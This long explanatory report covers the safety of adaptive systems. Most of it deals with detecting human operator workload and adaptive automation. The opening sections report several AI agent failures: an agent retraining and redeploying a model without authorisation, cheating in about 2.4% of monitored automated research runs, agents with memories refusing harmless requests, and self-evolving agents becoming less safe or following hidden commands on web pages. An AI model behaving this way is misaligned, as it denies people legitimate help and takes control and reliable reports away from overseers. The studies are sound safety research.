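The new model could also reproduce private information from its training data without access to the original source. TechRadar reports that it reproduced three of six planted items, including a fake access key. Irregular also found that this kind of retraining can make a model stop refusing requests it had learned to refuse.

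The test gave the agent unusually strong reasons to retrain the model, which could not have known an invented language, and everything it needed to do so. A human engineer might well have suggested the same repair, but would normally need approval before replacing a model that other services depend on. Irregular similarly argues that training a model and deploying one can each be legitimate, while the combination produces lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the agent had evidence of usefulness and access to the system, but condition c was missing. Organisations can avoid this failure by denying a maintenance agent access to weights or deployment, and a later section covers such limits.

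A ban on unauthorised training would not cover every change to a model's weights. The Rio Times describes a test that MIT researchers published in November, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

An agent can also make a model safer by retraining it, if safety is the goal. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* reports that Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of the more powerful Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 ideas and settled on a training method that used about 2,400 examples. This brought the early model much closer to the finished one on ten behaviour problems. People chose the problems and judged the results. They had reason to check, because Anthropic found cheating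 in 39 of the 1,601 automated research runs it monitored (about 2.4%).

### Do the remedies restore the original level?

The easiest remedy is to add reminders to the agents' instructions. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and to make independent decisions. For the workflow, they added a reminder about safety to the final step. Liu and colleagues also added safety instructions. The table gives the share of harmful or unsafe responses at each stage. The row for Liu and colleagues averages their results for 11 models in four areas.

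| Test | Before | After self-evolution | With reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agent with memory, Shao and colleagues | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Misleading histories, Shao and colleagues | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Misleading histories, Liu and colleagues | 12.5% | 66.4% | 53.2% |
| Workflow, Shao and colleagues | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The reminders helped in every row, but none came close to restoring the original level. The individual results behind these averages also varied widely. In Liu and colleagues' test, a reminder stopped all of GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but none of those in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the reminder, though only by two cases out of ten.

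Reminders worked much better against malicious downloads for some models. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 95% of the projects without a reminder and under 3% with one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved almost as much. These models could evidently recognise much of the hidden code but did not look for it unprompted. The acceptance rate of Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell only from 88% to 87%. An agent that refused every project would score perfectly on this test, so a developer would also need to check how many safe projects a reminded agent refuses.

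Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had trained itself, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. Mao and colleagues had more success with skills. Their method reduced the harm carried into new sessions by 16 percentage points and lowered usefulness by at most 1.3 points.

Another approach is to let agents remember their refusals. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the benign memories. When the agents remembered refusing those tasks, the success rate of attacks on them rose much less, but they also began to refuse harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. When they remembered only carrying out harmful tasks, they became steadily less safe. Agents seem to repeat their remembered behaviour whether or not it suits the new task.

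### Longer and less controlled runs

In one experiment outside the laboratory, by contrast, attacks succeeded less often under instructions that an agent had rewritten for itself. Liu and colleagues ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents write the posts. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which an agent can edit the file that holds its core instructions. The team then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to agents running on four different models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden hostile commands. The attacks succeeded in 24 of the 120 tests, compared with 35 under the original instructions.

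The forum's content may explain this, since 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety. Liu and colleagues suspect that human interference had skewed the content. The agents had apparently learned caution from what they read, and a forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect. Starting instructions also mattered, since agents that began with strict security rules rarely rewrote them. Agents that did learn from the forum stored the lessons in many places, including logs, program code and skill files, which makes their changes hard to monitor.

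The other experiments used benchmarks, and AI models judged many of the results. The models tested by Shao, Zhao, Liu and their colleagues all date from January 2026 or earlier, and many are open models that started with weaker safety training than the best closed ones. Newer models may do better, although Gemini 3 Pro gave unsafe responses in 77.5% of cases when given misleading histories, more than the average for the older models in Shao and colleagues' test.

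It is also hard to tell which update caused a failure. *SEABench* (2026) criticises Shao and colleagues for comparing overall safety before and after self-evolution without tracing failures to particular updates. It introduces a benchmark of longer tasks designed to trace them. Zhao and colleagues' test with padding partly answers this criticism by showing that memories as a group cause harm, but it does not identify the memory responsible.

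Even 800 steps are few for an agent that works every day for a year. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence about what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair. A bad lesson can survive the repair if the agent has already used the faulty note to write another note or skill, and a test run immediately afterwards can miss it.

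## How much do operators differ, and how much does one operator change?

Adaptive automation that responds to the operator's state must first estimate that state. No sensor measures overload directly, so designers infer it from signals that tend to rise or fall with it. But those signals also vary between people, between days and over a single shift.

### From signal to judgement

A system can ask operators how heavy their workload feels, but the question interrupts their work. Their performance may reveal a problem only after it has begun. Christensen, Estepp and colleagues (2013) add in *The Effects of Day-to-Day Variability of Physiological Data on Operator Functional State* that people who mainly supervise automation produce little performance to measure. Task events, such as the number of warnings on a screen, show how much the job demands but not how well a particular operator is coping.

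Physiological signals are always available, but stress is not the only thing that affects them. Skin conductance, for example, rises with stress, but Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight* that it also responds to movement, body temperature and novelty.

Some signals are better than others for detecting when a task is demanding. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) recorded 83 people who did a memory task, drove in a simulator or played video games. They used programs called classifiers to tell demanding periods from easy ones, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random demanding period above a random easy one. Eye tracking alone scored 0.83, facial movements 0.74, and body signals such as heart activity and skin conductance 0.62. Combining the signals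 raised the score to as much as 0.87.

Most working systems use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes, usually on the scalp. Kulkarni and Kuber (2026), in *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems*, reviewed 27 systems that estimated a person's state and responded to it, and 19 of them used EEG. Eight of the 27 relied on a threshold, and 16 used machine learning instead. A typical threshold rule classifies workload as high when theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) are more than 1.2 times as strong as alpha waves (8 to 13).

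Christensen and colleagues' experiment shows how a classifier reaches its judgement:

1. People work at an easy and a difficult version of a task while sensors record their EEG, eye movements and heartbeat.
2. Software cuts the recording into 40-second windows, starting a new one every five seconds. It describes each window by 193 numbers, such as the blink rate and the strength of each type of brain wave at each electrode.
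3. It rescales each number by its average and spread, so that large numbers do not swamp small ones.
4. The classifier learns which combinations of numbers go with easy work and which with difficult work.
5. It labels new windows as easy or difficult.

The meaning of "high workload" depends on how researchers label the training data. Christensen and colleagues used task difficulty. Oppelt and colleagues did the same, and state that their classifiers estimate the task's demands rather than the person's mental state. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (2026) used questionnaire scores and counted roughly the top third in each data set as high, so "high" there depends on who took part and what they were doing.

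Xu and colleagues asked pilots to rate their workload from 0 to 10 after each part of a flight. Some people give high ratings for everything, so the researchers calculated

deviation = rating − pilot's average − task's average + overall average

and called any positive deviation high. Suppose the overall average is 5 and the average for landings is 5.5. (These figures are invented.) A pilot who averages 6 and rates a landing 7 has a deviation of 0.5, and so does a pilot who averages 4 and rates it 5. This makes the two pilots comparable, but it requires all of a pilot's ratings, which exist only after the flight.

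None of these labels marks the point at which an operator can no longer cope. A system that takes over work when its classifier outputs "high" therefore relies on the assumption that an operator labelled "high" is overloaded.

### Differences between people

Researchers estimate how well a classifier will work for a new operator by training it on all participants except one, testing it on that person, and repeating this for each participant. Xu and colleagues did this with 35 pilots, who each wore a chest strap and a wristband in a Cessna 172 during take-off, a steep turn, a stall and a landing. They scored the results by macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing between two equally common classes scores about 0.5 on this measure. The best scores for unseen pilots were 0.61 for stress and 0.60 for workload.

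When the classifier had already trained on data from the same pilot, the best scores rose to 0.85 and 0.79. However, overlapping windows from the same part of a flight could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have recognised the moment in the flight rather than the pilot's state. Even the scores for unseen pilots are slightly inflated, because the researchers rescaled each pilot's signals using data from the whole flight, which a system running in the cockpit would not yet have.

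Other recent tests on people not included in the training data also gave modest results. In *Neuro-Informed Joint Learning Enhances Cognitive Workload Decoding in Portable BCIs* (2025), a classifier used an EEG headband to sort the workload of 21 people in a driving simulator into three levels. It was right 62.7% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) tested wearable sensors on 21 people and reported an average balanced accuracy (the average of the shares classified correctly in each state) of 0.71. The standard deviation between people was 0.135, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in six would score below 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

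A system may be able to detect when its operator is someone it was not trained on. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) trained a classifier on one person's EEG recordings to tell whether they were imagining moving their left or right hand. Its accuracy dropped considerably on six of eight other people. One detection method clearly separated the first person's recordings from everyone else's, so a system could use it to withhold predictions until it has been calibrated for the new person.

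People also differ in how much help they want. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) gave 303 students a questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks. They also asked the students how much computer assistance they would want in an imaginary target-detection task. Low scorers wanted 67.5% assistance on average, and high scorers wanted 61.5%.

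Thropp and colleagues then gave 36 of the students a real task, spotting brief lines and tones with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Students who scored low on attentional control spent 44% of their time at the most automated setting they could choose, compared with 29% for high scorers. But the overall test for a link between attentional control and chosen setting was not significant. The paper's claim that the two are inversely proportional is stronger than this evidence supports.

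In a second experiment, another 32 students worked at a setting they could not change. They generally distinguished targets better than the students who could choose. Thropp and colleagues suggest that choosing took effort, or that people did not notice when they needed more help. The evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments, but it is a reason not to treat an operator's preference as a measure of how much help they need.

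### Differences between days

Christensen and colleagues trained eight people on a NASA computer task that simulates the work of an aircraft crew, until their scores stopped improving. The participants then did the task on five days spread over a month. A classifier trained and tested on data from the same day was right 99% of the time. When tested on a day not used in training, the best classifier, a neural network trained on the other four days, was right 83% of the time.

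The participants' performance did not change significantly between days, so the fall in accuracy came from changes in the signals. In some cases a signal was higher during difficult work on the first day and lower during difficult work on the second, so no fixed threshold on that signal could correctly identify difficult work on both days.

The real gap is probably smaller than the one between these figures. Christensen and colleagues chose test windows at random from the same recordings as the training windows, and neighbouring windows shared 35 of their 40 seconds, so the 99% partly reflects testing on near-copies of the training data. But the 83% may be too high for live use, because the team rescaled the test data using averages from the whole test set.

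*Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* (Roy, Hinss and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 competition that set a harder version of the problem. The competition used recordings of 15 people doing a later version of the same task in three sessions, a week apart. Teams received labelled data from the first two sessions and had to identify three levels of workload in the third. The best of ten valid entries was right 54% of the time, and three entries did no better than chance. Some large neural networks did very well when their designers trained them on one of the first two sessions and tested them on the other, but failed on the third.

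The two studies used different methods, so their results do not conflict. Christensen and colleagues left out the medium level of difficulty, used 40 seconds of data for each judgement and included eye and heart signals. The competition used all three levels and two-second samples of EEG, from which the organisers had removed traces of eye movement and heartbeat. Nobody in the competition used the unlabelled data from the third session to adjust a classifier, so its results show how well a fixed classifier works in a later session, not what recalibration could achieve.

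Some of the variation comes from the electrodes rather than the person's mind. The review *Dataset Fragmentation, Cognitive Variability, and Reproducibility Challenges in EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces* lists small shifts in the electrodes and changes in their electrical contact alongside fatigue and learning.

### Changes within a session

Much of the drop in accuracy between days had already appeared within one day. Christensen and colleagues tested their neural network on data recorded seconds, minutes, about an hour, and one day to two weeks after the training data. Accuracy fell significantly between seconds and an hour, then only slightly more over the longer intervals, and it was no lower after two weeks than after one day.

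Xu and colleagues tried to predict a pilot's state in one part of a flight from the other parts of the same flight. The best scores were only 0.53 for stress and 0.39 for workload. The test was very hard because the classifier had at most three examples per pilot to learn from. The labels made it harder, since a pilot's four deviations add up to about zero, so leaving out a high one tends to leave low ones for training.

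The operator's state also changes during a session, and the system is supposed to detect that change. In *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026) found that student pilots reported more exhaustion after flying, and that their skin conductance and temperature rose steadily across flights. They interpret this as a build-up of fatigue. It may be, but in Xu and colleagues' flights, skin temperature tracked flight time so closely that it partly indicated elapsed time. A signal that rises for an hour could reflect a tiring operator or a warming cabin, and a classifier may not be able to distinguish between them.

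### How many alarms are correct?

Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if overload is uncommon. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and a detector is right 85% of the time both in overload and in normal work. (The figures in this example are invented.) If it makes a judgement every five seconds, it makes 720 an hour:

- 72 fall in periods of overload. The detector reports about 61 of them and misses 11.
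- 648 fall in normal periods. It wrongly reports overload in about 97 of them.

That makes 158 alarms, of which 61, or about 39%, are correct. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of time in overload, s is the share of overload the detector catches, and f is the share of normal time in which it raises an alarm. If overload occupied only 2% of the time, about 10% of the alarms would be correct.

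A detector's accuracy in a study can therefore be higher than the share of its alarms that are correct in use. Christensen and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal amounts of easy and difficult work. If a detector were 83% accurate in both conditions and the operator were overloaded 10% of the time, 35% of its alarms would be correct. If its accuracy fell to 60%, as it might with an unfamiliar pilot, the share would be 14%.

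Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more overload. If a detector missed 40% of overload and raised an alarm in 3% of normal time, 69% of its alarms would be correct. Waiting for two alarms in a row would help a great deal if errors were independent, but they are not when successive windows share most of their data or when the errors come from the way one person's body responds.

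Christensen and colleagues argue that 83% accuracy would still be very useful, provided the operator and system together cope better with overload than they would without monitoring. Whether they do depends on how the system responds to an alarm. A false alarm that dims part of a display does little harm, but one that takes a task away from a pilot mid-manoeuvre could do a lot. The next section covers whether adaptive aiding helps overall.

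### Four ways to fit the detector to the operator

The simplest design uses **one threshold or classifier for everyone**. It needs labelled recordings from many people, but none from the new operator. Engineers can test it once and keep it fixed. However, its accuracy on unseen people is modest, and the recordings must cover the tasks the operator will do. When Oppelt and colleagues left one kind of task out of training, their classifier's accuracy collapsed on some of the missing tasks. The review *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* reports that accuracy typically drops sharply on tasks absent from training.

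**Calibration for each person** needs labelled periods of easy and difficult work from every operator, preferably on several days. Data from more days improved Christensen and colleagues' neural network but did not consistently help their other two classifiers. Xu and colleagues conclude that four flight segments per pilot are too few. Each detector is fixed once calibrated, but every operator has a different version with its own error rate. A safety case that gives only the average error rate would hide the operators for whom the detector works badly.

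**Daily recalibration** adds a short session at the start of work. In Christensen and colleagues' study, recalibrating with two and a half minutes each of easy and difficult work from the new day improved accuracy over the following minutes. The improvement about an hour later was less certain (p = 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold), and there was no significant benefit the next day. The team thinks combining baselines from several days with a brief daily session is likely to be adequate. That is optimistic given only eight participants, especially for an eight-hour shift.

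A new calibration is also hard to check before the shift begins. Five more minutes of recording, reserved for testing, would contain only seven separate 40-second windows. If the detector got all seven right, and errors were independent between windows, this would show with 95% confidence only that its accuracy was above about 65%.

The remaining option is **a model that keeps adapting to the operator** during work. It needs a continuous stream of data and, ideally, regular labels of the operator's true state, which are rarely available. Some methods work without labels. *Multi-Feature Riemannian Hypergraph for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface* (2026) describes a decoder of imagined movements that realigns its recent data whenever a new sample arrives. This suits a person who switches between imagined movements, because no single movement dominates the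 average for long. But overload or fatigue can last for hours, and a model that adjusts to the average may learn to treat either state as normal.

Suppose a workload index averages 50 when an operator is coping, and the system raises an alarm when the index is more than 15 above the operator's baseline. (All figures are invented.) Every minute, the baseline moves 5% of the way towards the current index. The operator becomes overloaded and the index jumps to 70. The alarm sounds at once, but after six minutes the baseline has risen from 50 to above 55 and the alarm stops, although the operator is still overloaded. After an hour the baseline is about 69. If the operator then rests for ten minutes, the baseline falls only to about 61, so no alarm sounds when the operator becomes overloaded again.

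The operator model is now itself an adaptive system, even if the automation it controls follows fixed rules, so the safety case has to cover every baseline the model could reach. Like the hospital models described earlier, it also influences its own data, because relieving an overloaded operator changes the signals the model learns from. Operators may also change their behaviour in response, which a later section covers.

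Projection, the remedy for drifting controllers, would help here. If the baseline could never rise above 54, an index of 70 would always set off the alarm. But for a colleague whose index averages 60 when they are coping, the alarm would sound at 69, only nine points above that average. The designer would need a separate range for each person, which would again require individual calibration.

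## Does adapting to the operator's state make the work safer?

Detecting that an operator is overloaded helps only if the work then changes. The operator or the software has to decide which task to move between them, in which direction and when, and whether the operator can refuse. In laboratory experiments, adaptive automation has on average made work somewhat easier and performance somewhat better, but there is hardly any evidence that it prevents accidents in service.

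### Who decides

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, distinguishes static, adaptable and adaptive automation. Static automation, such as an ordinary autopilot, keeps the same division of work unless the pilot switches a mode on or off. With adaptable automation, the pilot can also choose how much the machine does. With adaptive automation, the machine makes that choice based on the pilot's state or the situation.

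Adaptable automation lets the pilot choose the setting, but choosing is one more task for someone who may already be too busy. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 empirical papers and warned that operators may not realise they need help until it is too late. However, choosing keeps people involved. In one of the experiments, overall performance was better when the system decided, but operators had less workload, more trust and better situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) when they decided themselves. In another, workload was lower when the system decided, so the review does not show that either arrangement is better in general.

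Operators can also keep some control after the system has decided to help. In a prototype for naval command centres, which de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe, the computer always forms its own view of each ship or aircraft nearby. What it does with that view depends on the level of automation:

- Advice: it shows its view if the officer asks.
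- Consent: it points out where its view differs from the officer's, and the officer decides.
- Veto: it acts and informs the officer, who can intervene.
- System: it acts alone.

The prototype shifts work between the officer and the computer one contact at a time, so each can identify some of the aircraft. When the officer is overloaded, the computer takes the contacts that matter least to the officer's picture of the situation. It can also step in when the officer has overlooked a single contact, such as an unidentified aircraft inside a set range.

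False alarms affect how much control the system should take. In the previous section's example, only 39% of overload alarms were correct. Taking over a task on every alarm would be worthwhile only if the benefit of relieving an overloaded operator was at least 1.6 times the harm of taking over from one who was not overloaded. An offer of help that the operator can ignore should meet this condition more easily, but an overloaded operator may have no time to consider the offer.

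### What triggers a change

De Greef and Arciszewski describe five kinds of trigger, following a list by Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell:

- **Critical events**, such as a hostile missile coming within a set distance. These are often easy to define in advance, but they do not show how well the operator is coping.
- **Performance**, such as errors or slow reactions. Besides revealing problems late, it can be hard to measure in real work, where there may be no objective record of the right answer and too few events each minute for a reliable estimate.
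- **Physiology**. The body responds to workload with a delay, and signs of strain may mean that the operator is working harder and still doing well.
- **Models of the operator**, which predict workload from the situation. The naval model counts the contacts and gives extra weight to unknown, suspect and hostile ones. It can anticipate a busy period, but this simple version ignores differences between officers.
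- **Combinations** of these, which are less vulnerable to the weakness of any one measure.

Workload ratings alone may not be enough to trigger adaptation when operators fall behind. In an experiment, eight Dutch naval officers and assistants had more trouble keeping up in simulated smuggling missions than in traditional warfare. More contacts were waiting for identification and the participants responded more slowly, but they did not rate their workload any higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think they kept it comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area and accepting more risk elsewhere. One participant said his ratings should often have been at the maximum because he had not finished the work.

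### What the experiments found

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. The table's last column converts g into the chance that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation does better than one without it, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread.

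| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Chance of doing better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.40 | not stated | 61% |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 60% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 58% |

The safety figure comes mainly from indirect measures, such as situation awareness and responses to failures, because the studies seldom had accident rates. Its confidence interval corresponds to a chance of 51% to 65%, so the true benefit could be negligible.

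The analysis also counted systems as adaptive if the user initiated the change, and it compared adaptive systems with both static automation and manual work. The averages therefore do not isolate the effect of letting the system decide. Johnson does not list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, so a small average benefit could hide some systems that help a great deal and others that do harm.

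Johnson found the strongest gains with triggers based on the operator's state and the weakest with triggers based on performance, but gives no separate figures for the two types. Some operators worried that the system would take over whenever they made a mistake. They may also change how they work to prevent this, as the next section discusses.

Wilson and Russell's 2007 experiment is among the better evidence for state-based triggers. Operators controlled simulated drones while a neural network estimated their workload from physiological signals and switched on help when it was high. The operators performed better than with no help or with help at random times. The experiment also compared triggering help at a difficulty level set for each operator with triggering it at a level based on the group average. The individual levels improved performance more, which supports calibrating a system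 to each person.

The comparison with random help matters because almost any useful aid improves performance while it is on. Another experiment, with 36 people, tested timing more directly. In one group, each person's EEG determined when a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control. A second group received the same sequences of switches, so the timing did not depend on their own state, and a third group received random sequences. Adaptive aiding improved performance, which suggests that the timing of the switches mattered.

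Triggering automation based on the operator's performance can also help. In an experiment on supervising several unmanned vehicles, automation turned on when a person's detection of changes fell below a threshold. People detected more changes and had a lower workload with this automation than with static automation.

*Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012) reports a less favourable result from a study of 60 students. The students remotely controlled a simulated ground vehicle, watched its video feed for threats and reported changes to icons on a map. The map task switched between easy and hard every six minutes. For 29 of them, the vehicle could drive itself for all or part of the session.

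When the automatic driving switched on and off, these students correctly identified 40.8% of the map changes, compared with 43.3% when it stayed on. The difference is about 0.25 on a scale similar to Hedges' g. Their heart rate also varied less when it switched on and off, which usually indicates higher workload. Taylor's description of the adaptive version as "clearly detrimental" is too strong, because the students did not rate their workload as higher and were slightly better at distinguishing threats from harmless people.

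The experiment also gave adaptation little chance to succeed. The system followed the scripted difficulty of the map task, with a three-minute delay, rather than measuring anyone's state. Taylor chose the delay to allow for the time a real system would need to detect a change. As a result, help was present for exactly half of the hard periods and half of the easy ones, no better than random timing would achieve on average. The driving was easy, with only eight turns in 24 minutes, so automating it did little for someone struggling with the map.

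The other 31 students had a beep to signal map changes. The beep helped with the difficult task, but students identified fewer changes when it was adaptive (50.3%) than when it was always on (59.7%), unsurprisingly, since the adaptive beep was off half the time. More usefully, Taylor concludes that automation should relieve the kind of demand that is overloading the operator.

### Handing work back to a person

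A system that takes over a task may later have to return it to a person, perhaps because the automation has failed. People are then often slower or less accurate than if they had been doing the task by hand all along. The usual explanation is a loss of situation awareness, since people tend to pay less attention to information that the machine is handling. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation did more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse.

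Drivers also need time to take back control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to do so when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 metres per second to travel between 60 and 780 metres. A warning timed for the average driver would come too late for the slowest. Even after taking the wheel, a driver may still not know where the other cars are.

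Vogl and colleagues recommend ample warning before a handover, with clear signals about when and why control is changing. This works if the system can detect in advance that it will give up control. Griffiths and colleagues studied the harder case, in which automation misses something and gives no warning.

Their 204 students worked as air traffic controllers in three 30-minute simulation sessions. Pairs of aircraft sometimes came into conflict, meaning they would pass too close to each other. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the others, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to decide whether to act. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students whose automation only highlighted aircraft resolved the missed conflicts faster.

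Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues used the last two ratings before each failure to predict how the student would respond. The later rating came about three minutes before the failure, which would give an adaptive system some time to act. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more when their trust was above it.

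*Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, suggested different warning signs. It found no effect of workload. Increased trust slowed the response of people whose trust was already average or high, and increased fatigue sped up the response of people who were usually less tired than others. This experiment measured response time and the later one measured the share of conflicts resolved, so their findings on trust and fatigue do not strictly contradict each other. But the findings are a poor basis for a trigger, because a rise in trust would predict a slower response in the earlier study and a better chance of resolving the conflict in the later one.

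Fatigue also makes it hard to decide which way a task should move. More automation would relieve a tired controller, but the 2025 results suggest that this controller would also catch fewer of its failures. Suppose the controller would miss a share m of conflicts when working by hand. The automation misses a share q, and the controller catches a share r of those. Automation then leaves fewer conflicts unresolved only if

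q × (1 − r) < m

In the experiment, q was 0.2. If a tired controller working by hand would miss 10% of conflicts (an invented figure), automation would help only if the controller caught more than half of its failures. If q were 0.01, automation would help even if the controller caught none of them. A rule that always gives a tired person more automation is therefore safe only if the automation is reliable enough. Otherwise it may be better to reduce the traffic or bring in a colleague.

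### Switching back and forth

Successful help can remove the signal that triggered it. In an invented example, an operator's workload index is 70 without help and 55 with it, and the system helps whenever the index is above 60. The help comes on at 70, the index falls to 55, the help goes off, and the index returns to 70. If the system checks once a minute, the task switches between the operator and the system every minute for as long as the busy period lasts, even with a perfect sensor.

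Changing the level of automation can itself cause problems. Taylor cites several studies in which a change briefly worsened performance, workload or situation awareness, and Saghafian and colleagues also report that too many adjustments disrupt the operator.

Engineers prevent this by setting **separate thresholds** for switching on and off, a technique called hysteresis. If the help comes on above 60 but goes off only below 45, an index of 55 leaves it on. At constant demand, the system cannot cycle if

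on threshold − off threshold ≥ R

where R is the amount by which the help lowers the index. Here R is 15, which matches the gap between 60 and 45.

Noise requires a wider gap. If each reading can be wrong by up to 3 points in either direction, the gap must be at least R + 6, or 21, so the off threshold falls to 39. The help then stays on longer, until the operator's index would be between 57 and 51 without it. Until then, the operator is less involved than necessary. The designer could raise the on threshold instead, but help would then arrive later. R also varies from person to person, so a gap that suits one operator may still allow cycling with another.

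A **minimum dwell time** makes the system stay in each mode for a set period after a change. With a dwell time of five minutes, it can switch at most 12 times an hour, however often the signal changes. But an operator who becomes overloaded just after the help switches off may wait almost five minutes for it to return. Critical events therefore need to bypass the rule, which brings back the risk of frequent switching if the event detector is unreliable.

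A system can also wait for stronger evidence before it changes anything. Afergan (2014), working with a simulator for planning drone flights, proposed adapting only when the system is highly confident in its estimate of the user's state. Afergan also limited changes to parts of the display that the user had no reason to monitor, so a mistaken change would do less harm. But waiting for confidence adds delay, and Taylor's experiment shows that a three-minute delay can make adaptation no better timed than chance.

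### From the laboratory to service

Many of these experiments used students, who had little practice at the task and could not hurt anyone by failing. Professionals might recover better because they know their work. But the automation in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment failed six times in 90 minutes, so the students had good reason to watch it closely. In real use, an operator may supervise a system for months without seeing a failure, and may be less ready when one comes.

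The naval experiment came closer to real work. Its eight participants had several years of operational experience. They performed better with adaptive automation than without it, and their reported workload and trust did not differ. But the scenarios took place in a simulator and lasted only about 20 minutes each.

Long-term effects are even less clear. None of the studies in Johnson's analysis measured whether operators kept their manual skills over a long period. Two tested how well people did the task by hand after using the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

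Accidents are too rare for experiments of this size to measure. As an invented example, suppose operators make one serious error every 10,000 hours, and adaptive automation halves that rate. In 100,000 hours with each system, operators would make on average ten serious errors without adaptation and five with it. Even if the two systems were equally safe, a split of 15 errors at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Taylor's 60 students completed only 96 hours of work in total. The average benefits found in the laboratory cannot establish the accident rate of adaptive automation in a cockpit, so a safety case for it would need a separate analysis of how each handover could fail.

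## What happens when the operator and the system adapt to each other?

Operators adapt too. A pilot who flies a damaged aircraft for an hour gets used to it and starts moving the stick differently. If the controller is learning during the same hour, pilot and controller are each adjusting to something that keeps changing, and together they can fail at a task that either could have managed alone.

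### Two corrections for one error

Suppose the best gain for the whole control loop is 4, but the pilot moves the stick 2 units for every unit of error and the controller turns each unit of stick movement into 4 units of response. The loop gain is then 2 × 4, or 8. Pilot and controller can both detect that the response is twice as strong as it should be, but each can change only its own part.

If the pilot's gain is 2 and the controller's is 4, the loop gain is 8. If it should be 4, halving either gain would correct it. But if the pilot and controller both halve their gains at once, the loop gain drops to 2. The response is now half as strong as it should be, so both double their gains and the loop gain returns to 8. This cycle repeats indefinitely, even though each correction would have been right if the other side had not adapted.

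To see when the loop settles, measure the error in doublings, as e = log₂(loop gain / 4). It starts at 1. If the pilot corrects a share a of the error at each step and the controller corrects a share b, then

e_new = (1 − a − b) × e

Suppose a pilot and an adaptive controller both try to bring the loop gain to 4. At each step, the pilot corrects a fraction a of the error and the controller simultaneously corrects a fraction b, with the error measured on a log scale. The loop gain settles at 4 only if a + b is between 0 and 2. If the pilot overcorrects by a tenth (a = 1.1) and the controller is fixed (b = 0), the loop gain settles quickly. If the controller also overcorrects by a tenth, a + b is 2.2 and the swings grow, with the loop gain going from 8 to 1.7 and then to 10.9.

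The usual remedy is to make the machine learn much more slowly than the person. If the pilot corrects the whole error at each step and the controller only a tenth of it, the loop gain falls from 8 to 3.7, rises to 4.03, and then settles. But a slow controller gives little help just after sudden damage. The pilot also does most of the adapting, ending with a gain of about 1.07 while the controller's gain is still about 3.76. If a colleague who usually uses a gain of 2 then takes over, the loop gain jumps to about 7.5. Since operators differ so much, a controller that has settled with one person may be poorly tuned for the next.

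### How pilots adjust to an aircraft

Pilots do adjust in roughly this way. The engineer Duane McRuer proposed a "crossover model", which Jackson, in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, describes as treating pilot and aircraft together as a gain, an integration and a time delay. In mathematical form,

Y_p × Y_c = ω_c × e^(−τs) / s

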